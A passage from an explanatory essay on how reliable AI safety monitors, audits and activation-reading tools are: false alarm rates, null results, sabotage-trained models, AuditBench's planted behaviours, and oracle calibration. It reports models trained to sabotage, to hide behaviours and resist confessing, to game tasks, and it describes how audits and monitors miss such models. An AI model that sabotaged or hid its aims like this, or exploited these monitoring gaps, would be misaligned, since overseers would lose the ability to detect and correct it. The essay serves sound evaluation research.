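| False alarm rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
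|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Perfect detection would add only one true flag, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would spare reviewers 900 transcripts. Reviewers also can't tell from the number of flags whether any misconduct occurred. Even if harmless transcripts trigger the monitor independently, the number of false flags will typically vary by about 30 from week to week, so 9 true flags would not stand out in the total.

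A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. If a stronger model reads the flagged transcripts, keeps 90% of the bad ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the 1,000 harmless ones, about 8 true and 10 false cases remain. In a week without misconduct, only the 10 false cases remain. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the first monitor has already removed the obviously harmless transcripts, and the second model's false alarm rate will be higher on the harder ones that are left than on ordinary transcripts.

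Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a search of this kind in 2026, looking for cases in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, which was a retrieval failure in the terms of the table above. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI models.

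The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A false alarm rate of only 0.1% in Claude's review would have produced about 9,200 false cases.

Finding the four known incidents again is useful evidence that the search works, but four is a very small sample. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble undiscovered incidents.

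### How often monitors raise false alarms

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is far below what language models achieve on hard cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same kind of request, but only one involves misbehaviour. The misbehaviour is either breaking safety rules or permissions, giving in to a misleading hint, or gaming the task, for example by satisfying an automatic check without solving the problem. For the misleading hints, the researchers kept only cases in which a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the hint's wrong answer after seeing it.

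The table gives results for four of the monitors with three prompts. The first figure in each cell is the share of misbehaviour the monitor missed, and the second is its false alarm rate on harmless responses.

| Monitor | Verdict only | Verdict with quoted evidence | Verdict after labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
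| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

With the simplest prompt, 70% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags on this test would be correct, because half of the responses involve misbehaviour. With the same error rates on a million transcripts, 10 of them bad, it would catch 8 or 9 of the bad ones and raise about 360,000 false alarms. Its false alarm rate on everyday transcripts should be much lower, because the harmless responses in the test are easy to mistake for misbehaviour. Many come from situations that encourage misbehaviour, which most real transcripts don't involve. The models tested are also inexpensive ones from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

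The false alarm rate rose for three of the four monitors when the prompt asked for evidence, even though it also told them to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 36% to 58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request leads monitors to read too much into text that is easy to quote. The fourth monitor, Qwen3-14B, made fewer errors of both kinds.

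Across all 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation is moderate, so some monitors are better overall than others. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both measures.

Fine-tuning helped mainly with the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. A small Qwen model initially missed 59% of the safety violations in code. After training on examples of these violations, it missed none and had a false alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task. Training the same model on questions with misleading hints reduced misses almost everywhere, but raised the false alarm rate to between 64% and 93%.

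*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that read images by having them list the differences between two screenshots of a web page. One visual property had changed in 3,900 pairs, and the other 500 pairs were identical. That small set of identical pairs was enough to measure how often each model invented differences, which the changed pairs alone could not have shown. InternVL3.5 was right about all 500 identical pairs, but only because it reported almost nothing, and it found just 4% of the real changes. GLM-4.6V-Flash found 17% of the real changes but invented differences in 24% of the identical pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41% and invented differences in fewer than 2%.

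### A blind audit with two clean models

An audit needs the same kind of control, in this case models known to have no hidden behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two such models in a test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They also trained three models to sabotage the company's own work while behaving normally on most other tasks. They did not train these models to evade an audit, and all three sometimes sabotaged openly.

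All five models came from the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. One clean model was that version itself. The other was trained further on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. It was a useful control because an auditor could not assume that a model with extra training was a saboteur.

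An auditing agent tested the models with the settings the company uses before a release, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, estimating a probability of more than 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company and less than 50% for each clean model.

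"Less than 50%" is only weak reassurance. The clean models behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, and one of them had written a clearly misleading report when acting as a monitor. The auditor looked for more evidence of sabotage in them but found nothing clear. In a real audit, the team would have investigated these warning signs further.

The agent by itself found only the saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible. It usually recognised the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts and scored it correctly, but did not mention it in its overall report. Those two models' average scores were also no higher than the clean models'.

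Averaging the scores hid the evidence of sabotage. Suppose 2,090 transcripts have an average score of 3 out of 10, and ten more that show sabotage each score 9. Those ten would raise the overall average only to 3.03, which nobody would notice. All five models also misbehaved erratically in many transcripts that had nothing to do with sabotage, which made a small increase even harder to see. The human auditor avoided the problem by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

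An average score can hide rare evidence, so an auditor may read a model's worst transcripts instead. But even a harmless model has a highest-scoring transcript, just as every search has a top result. The auditor then has to judge whether the worst transcript is bad enough to count as evidence, and can compare it with the worst transcripts from the clean models.

The choice of clean models also affects how hard the test is. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the clean models had been as well behaved as released Claude models, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. Such models would have been like easy distractors. Even so, the saboteurs were easier to catch than they might have been, because they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. A saboteur would be much harder to find if its damage looked like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever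 it recognised a test.

The audit shows that the method can work, but it included too few models to give reliable error rates. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all clean models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both clean models in this audit.

### AuditBench has no clean models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide many more models to audit. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and presenting code written only to pass particular tests as a complete solution. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that describe it, and one of each pair had stronger training against confessing. They report that the models with the stronger training confessed in only about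 1% to 2% of attempts to make them do so.

An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and makes up to ten guesses at its planted behaviour. A second model checks whether any guess matches. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool uses another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text outside the chat format. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

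All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so an agent that submitted no guesses would fail. The agent's instructions do not offer "none" as an answer. They state that the researchers have planted a behaviour, as does a message the agent receives throughout its investigation. The message also asks the agent to keep searching even if it is certain that it has found the behaviour. The agent may submit fewer than ten guesses, but the instructions encourage it to get close to ten if the evidence supports that many.

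AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses, so an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as an agent that names only the right behaviour. This is a sensible way to compare tools, which is the benchmark's purpose, but it measures only detection. A company that used the same agent on a new model would receive up to ten suspected behaviours and would not know how many to expect from a harmless model.

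Some evidence suggests that the false alarm rate could be high. One tool alters the model's internal activations to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. In another set of runs, the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool that mostly sets up opportunities for serious sabotage. In half of the runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it ran its own tests for problems mentioned in them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised without Petri. Such false leads only lower the success rate on AuditBench, but in an audit of a clean model, the agent could report them as real faults.

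Adding clean models would be fairly simple. To teach behaviours through conversations, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour with 3,000 ordinary ones. A clean model could train only on ordinary conversations and then go through similar training against confessing, so that the agent couldn't identify it by its training or its refusal to confess. The agent would have to be told that there may be no planted behaviour, and the scoring would have to penalise false accusations.

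Even these models would not be free of quirks, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the ones Llama 3.3 70B already had. If an agent correctly reported one of those, a scoring program would count it as a false alarm, just as a search test penalises a system for finding a relevant page that nobody labelled.

### What "nothing found" is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit never flags a clean model. If the audit catches a third of the bad models, the result is "nothing found" for the other 67 and for all 900 clean ones. A model with this result has a 67/967 chance of being bad, or about 7%, compared with 10% before the audit. If the audit catches 95% of the bad models, only 5 of the 905 models with this result are bad, or about 0.6%.

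The general formula uses the share of bad models before the audit (π), the share of them that the audit catches (d), and its false alarm rate on clean models (f):

P(bad, given nothing found) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With π = 10%, this gives:

| Bad models caught (d) | Still bad, no false alarms | Still bad, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| 33% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
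| 58% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

In the top right cell, "nothing found" makes it slightly more likely that the model is bad, because this audit flags a larger share of clean models than of bad ones. A null result is reassuring only if d is higher than f, and AuditBench gives no estimate of f. When an audit is very sensitive, false alarms barely change how reassuring a null result is, but they make a flag much weaker evidence that a model is bad. With d at 95% and f at 30%, only 26% of the flagged models would be bad.

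AuditBench's detection rates of 22% and 58% may not apply to a real audit. The agent had to name the planted behaviour, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. However, it knew that there was something to find, which may have kept it searching for longer. A real hidden behaviour might also be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

Repeating an audit helps less than running independent audits, because an agent tends to miss the same behaviours every time. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong in only 17 of 64. If three audits each catch a third of bad models independently, a model that passes all three has about a 3% chance of being bad. In the extreme case where an audit always catches the same third, the chance stays at about 7% however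 often the company repeats it.

A different kind of audit adds more. With access to Petri's transcripts, the agent found the tendency to agree with users in 41 of 64 runs, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. This is a good reason to combine methods. According to *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

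A company also needs evidence that its detection rate is high. Anthropic's blind audit caught all three saboteurs, but an audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 95% of bad models, a company would have to run it on 59 of them and catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to models like those in the test.

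Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on a null result. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that broadly affects their behaviour without the company knowing. Three of the four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and the way the company trained these models. These three claims support a low π in the formula. The fourth relies on the company's alignment assessment, so its weight depends on how likely that assessment was to detect such misalignment.

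METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

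The review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's doubt about the methods is a doubt about whether d is high. If d might be low, a null result barely changes the probability of misalignment, and the case for low risk has to rest on how little harm a misaligned model could do. That case gets weaker as models become more capable.

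## Tools that put a model's activations into words

Most of the monitors and audits described so far rely on what a model writes. Other tools read its activations, the lists of numbers that a language model passes from layer to layer for each token. In Qwen2.5-7B each list has 3,584 numbers, which mean nothing to a person. An activation reader turns them into text, so it might reveal things the model never writes, such as a suspicion that someone is testing it. Often the activation does not contain what the auditor is looking for, and the tool should report that. The usual training does not teach these tools to do so, and the main studies of their reliability have not tested whether they can.

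### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from a copy of the model under study, the target model, with a small set of extra trained weights. The auditor runs the target model on some text and saves its activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, a program adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

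h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v but scales it to the length of h, so that the oracle can take activations from different sources.

The formula also hides one possible sign that there is nothing to report. Karvonen and colleagues sometimes gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, to find out what the fine-tuning had changed. If it had changed almost nothing, the difference would be close to zero, but the formula would scale it up to full length, so the oracle would receive noise at the same strength as a real change.

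The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions that shaped a conversation, such as the assistant's tone; yes/no questions about a text; and requests for the words just before or after the activations. In each case, training raises the probability of the known answer. If the activation does not contain that answer, the oracle does best by guessing the most common answer to such questions. None of the three tasks is designed to teach the reply "this is not in the activation". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

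Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that the questions about hidden instructions make this worse, because the activations often do not contain the answers. They replaced these questions with new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude splits the target model's written reasoning in two and asks a question about the second part that could plausibly be answered from the first part's activations. Training on these questions should reward guessing less. But like the retrieval developers who drop training questions without a relevant passage, Bauer and colleagues removed the unanswerable cases instead of labelling them.

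### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, the verbalizer, writes an explanation z of the activation h. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

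L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructed activation. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction error is small. The share of variance explained rises from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8 after the second. Always producing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

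An explanation such as "nothing notable here" receives a low reward because it gives the reconstructor little information. A guess that identifies the right subject can receive a higher reward even if its details are false. For example, a guess that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still indicates which dynasty the text is about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it most, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Results for individual texts were noisy.

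*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction cannot show that an explanation is true. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "harbour" for "airport" and "airport" for "harbour", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would stay the same, but a person would read false statements. Starting training from readable summaries makes such a code unlikely, but false explanations can produce good reconstructions without one. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from implausible explanations. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

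### What the explanations invent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims about the text the target model was reading, because anyone can compare these with the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training, but most were related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage never mentions.

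Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers use both patterns when they read explanations, but the patterns come from claims about the text, which can be checked against it. Nobody has the same kind of check for claims about what the model believed.

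The team did include a control for one such claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 mentioned a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of evaluation transcripts.

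With only 50 controls, however, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% is weak evidence. The rate also rises with the number of tokens the auditor samples, just as false matches become more likely in a larger collection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure is not calibrated and recommend it only for comparing conditions.

### Confidence scores for an oracle's answers

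If an oracle nearly always answers, a confidence score might show which answers to ignore. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests five kinds of score on a guessing game. Each of 20 target models has learned a different secret word, such as "moon" or "ship", and gives hints about it without writing it. The oracle has to name the word from the model's activations. Since the word is not in the text, the oracle cannot find it by reconstructing what the model read.

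The researchers used 100 prompts for the target models and three questions for the oracle, which gives 6,000 cases for each of four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The scores were:

- the probability of the words in the oracle's answer
- the share of 20 sampled answers that agree
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is
- the probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" when it must choose one of five confidence labels
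- forced choice, in which a program computes the probability of each of the 20 secret words as the answer and rescales the 20 probabilities to add up to 1

The table gives the range over the four oracles. AUROC here measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Confidence score | Right answers | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
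| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number an oracle writes is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. If the auditor has a list of possible answers, forced choice works best. For every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of its forced-choice answers were right. If the auditor has neither a list nor labelled examples, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among answers sampled at the standard temperature of 1.0. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, and with five labelled secret words, the auditor can tune it until average agreement matches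 accuracy. With more labels, rescaling the probability of the answer works about as well and takes one answer instead of 20.

Calibration fitted to labeled cases for some words does not fully carry over to other words. For the oracle based on Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the answer's probability to 0.02 when the calibration and test cases shared the same words. The error was 0.13 when the words differed, as they would for an auditor looking for an unknown secret.

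### Forced choice without the right word

Forced choice always names one of the 20 words. It uses the same softmax as a ranker trained with InfoNCE, so its confidence only reflects how the words on the list compare with each other. Torrielli and colleagues did not remove the true word in any run. In one variation they reduced the number of secret words to 10, 5 or 2, but they did not report forced choice for these smaller sets.

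They also point out that without any activations the oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. They did not test this with a run, and the argument is only about accuracy. The oracle could still be very confident, as the decision models that Munot tested often were when nothing on the list was right.

Forced choice recovers information that free answers leave out. Nearly all wrong free answers named none of the 20 words and were replies such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. Forced choice found the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases, depending on the oracle. So a free answer that misses the secret is poor evidence that the activation does not contain it.

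### Discarding answers that do not agree

On the same game, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. Without this filter, 46.6% of answers were right. The filter kept only 19.4% of cases, but accuracy among the answers it kept was 94.3%. Out of 1,000 cases, that leaves about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong before. The filter suits an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but an auditor who needs to know whether a secret exists would get no answer in four cases out of five, even though every one of these models had a secret.

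Because every model had a secret, the test also cannot show whether the filter would reject answers about an activation that contains no secret. Samples agree when the oracle has a strong habit of giving one answer, whatever the activation contains. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes/no questions, whatever the question. On a test for flattery, an oracle got only 50% of the answers right, which is chance, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from cases without it with an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor who read each "No" as "not present" would miss a signal that they could detect by setting a threshold on this gap.

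Doubling the strength of the injected activation during training also helped, raising a combined score for avoiding invented or mistaken details from 79% to 85%. Reinforcement learning was less successful, improving results on some tests and worsening them on others. Its judge rewarded answers that were specific, added some insight, and changed when the activations came from a different context. Rewarding that change should discourage habitual answers. But an honest "the activation does not show this" would score badly on specificity and insight, so the reward also favours making some claim instead.

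### One true account among close false ones

An explanation that contains errors can still help a monitor if the parts relevant to the monitor's task are true. Denamganaï tested this with conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A monitor had to pick the true account after reading either the transcript or an explanation of a single activation near the end of the conversation.

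Some lineups give the answer away, for example because all the false versions share an odd change. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with evidence from a different conversation. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor, the score a monitor gets without useful evidence. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (AUC − floor) / (1 − floor)

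AUC is the share of false accounts that the true one outscores, averaged over conversations. The table shows results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the results when the true account is reworded, so that a monitor cannot rely on the original wording.

| Monitor | AUC | Floor | Gain | Gain after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
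| Language model reading the NLA explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's reconstructor, comparing accounts with the explanation | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The result for the transcript is near-perfect partly because a model reading the transcript had already removed the false accounts it could not reject. Even so, most of the information that separates the true account from the false ones is missing from the explanations or hard to find in them. The explanations do convey the subject, since the language model reading them scored 0.857 when the false accounts came from other conversations. The results for Gemma-3-12B were similar, with a gain of about 25% from its NLA's explanations. An activation oracle, given only the request "Describe this text", led to a gain of 19%, although its developers did not train it on this kind of question.

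Every lineup contains a true account, and the language model must pick one. Denamganaï notes that two competing accounts can both be false, and that a monitor judging a single account needs a threshold, which the study does not set. The AUC compares accounts only within a conversation, which is like allowing a different threshold for each conversation. Denamganaï suggests that later work could set the threshold to give 1% false positives on control data.

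The shuffled runs already supply the half of such a test where the right response is "none of these", since evidence from another conversation should support none of the accounts on the list. Denamganaï used these runs only to see how often the true account came first. The scores monitors gave the top account in these runs could also help set a threshold for answering "none of these".

### When silence does not mean absence

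A second experiment by Denamganaï examined whether a hint had changed the target model's answer, which the transcript does not settle. The model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed its answer, and in others it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B. The 465 explanations for Qwen and 630 for Gemma described the question and its topic, but none mentioned a hint. The activations therefore held information about the hint's effect that the explanations left out.

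Training can also make an oracle less able to report one particular concept. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that hide a secret word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf" than oracles trained on other models. When the target models had trained only on the guessing game and gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so the information was present but didn't appear in their answers.

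A likely reason is that a concept present in every training example does not help predict the right answer for any one of them. An auditor who trains an oracle on the suspect model may teach it to leave out what the auditor is looking for. This does not always happen with activation readers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA from a model with a hidden objective, its explanations revealed that objective.

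However, they did so only at the right layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not mention the central concept. The best layer also varies between models. In the secret-word game, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle got 41% right when it read activations three-quarters of the way through the target model, but only 6% when it read them halfway through. Guessing would get 5% right.

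Even with a good layer, some concepts are much harder to find than others. When Torrielli and colleagues took the most common of 20 free answers as the oracle's reading, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "wave" or "song" in 300 attempts each. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides a certain word, and the Qwen3-8B oracle never names that word when the model isn't hiding it. If the word is "moon" and one reading does not produce it, the chance falls to 1.9%. If the word is "rock", the chance falls only to 8.9%.

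### Comparison with reading the transcript

These tools take extra work, so an auditor needs to know what they reveal that the transcript doesn't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a system named CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. Each experiment changes the prompt and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case, misleading parameter names led a model to make a coding mistake, which suggests that renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake.

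The experiments have measured outcomes, so predictions can be checked against them. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation reader up to five times. The readers were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many learned features. None of the three improved the predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

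The tools sometimes helped, as in the coding case, where the NLA's output showed how the model had understood the parameters. In other cases the output left out the relevant information or misled the predictor. It usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never described one as causing the other.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why this result may not apply to every use of the tools. Anyone who can sample from the model could find the right answers in this test by running the experiment, but auditors mainly use activation readers when no such check exists. Most of the behaviours were simple, like coding mistakes, and a model may represent something like deceiving a grader more distinctly. Auditors also often ask what the model believed rather than what would change its behaviour, and they can focus on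 unusually specific or surprising outputs. The secret-word game supports this caution, because its activations contain a word that is missing from the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from these differences. A statement that a model "believed" its action was legitimate is reassuring only if it implies that the model would otherwise have acted differently, which is a causal claim. The team would treat such claims as only suggestive evidence until the tools do better on tests that people can check.

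### A null test for an activation reader

An auditor could measure how an activation reader behaves when there is nothing to find by extending the secret-word game. The test needs three kinds of case:

| Case | Activations | List of 20 words | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | From the model that hides "moon" | Includes "moon" | "Moon" |
| Word removed | The same | "Star" replaces "moon" | None of these |
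| Unrelated text | From a model with no secret, reading recipes or news | Includes "moon" | None of these |

Replacing the word keeps the list at 20 words, so the list's length cannot affect the result. "Star" is a hard distractor, so the test should also include easier ones such as "spoon". The model with no secret should have had as much fine-tuning as the model with one, but on ordinary conversations, like the clean models in an audit.

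Next, the auditor subtracts from each word's score the average log-probability that the oracle gives the word on one set of unrelated texts. A corrected score near 0 means that the activation provides no evidence for the word. Suppose the suspect model's activations give "ship" a log-probability of −3.0 and "moon" −3.1. Forced choice would pick "ship". But if the averages on unrelated text are −3.4 for "ship" and −7.4 for "moon", the corrected scores are 0.4 and 4.3, so "moon" ranks first. The oracle gives "ship" a fairly high probability whatever the input, but the suspect's activations make "moon" about 74 times as likely as unrelated text does.

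The auditor then sets a threshold on the highest corrected score, using ten of the secret words and a fresh set of unrelated texts. As in a search system calibrated on no-answer queries, the auditor picks the threshold that allows 5% false alarms. Suppose this gives 1.2 for unrelated text and 2.9 for lists with the word removed. The auditor should use the higher one. The results for the other ten words might look like this, with 1,000 readings of each kind (all figures invented):

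| Threshold | Word present: right / wrong / no answer | False alarms, word removed | False alarms, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 / 440 / 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2, from unrelated text only | 500 / 130 / 370 | 380 | 50 |
| 2.9, from both | 390 / 20 / 590 | 50 | 4 |

The threshold of 1.2 would have passed a test that used only unrelated text, but it produces a false alarm on 38% of the lists that lack the right word. The stricter threshold loses 110 right answers.

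The reliability of the oracle's reports depends heavily on which null case is closer to a real audit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models hide a word on the list, and the auditor takes one reading from each model with the stricter threshold. About 80% of the words the oracle reports will be right if the other 950 models behave like the unrelated texts, but only about 29% if they behave like the lists with the word removed. The lower figure is the safer assumption because a real model always has something in its activations, often close to what the auditor is asking about.

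The number of models limits what the test can prove, because 300 readings from one model are not 300 independent cases. The auditor should also keep the results for each word separate, to see which words the oracle can find at all.

An NLA has no list, so the auditor would count how often its explanations mention a concept, such as a test, in transcripts that involve the concept and in transcripts that don't. The auditor would need to sample the same number of tokens from each group. The transcripts without the concept should include close cases, such as a conversation about school exams, as well as unrelated ones, such as recipes.
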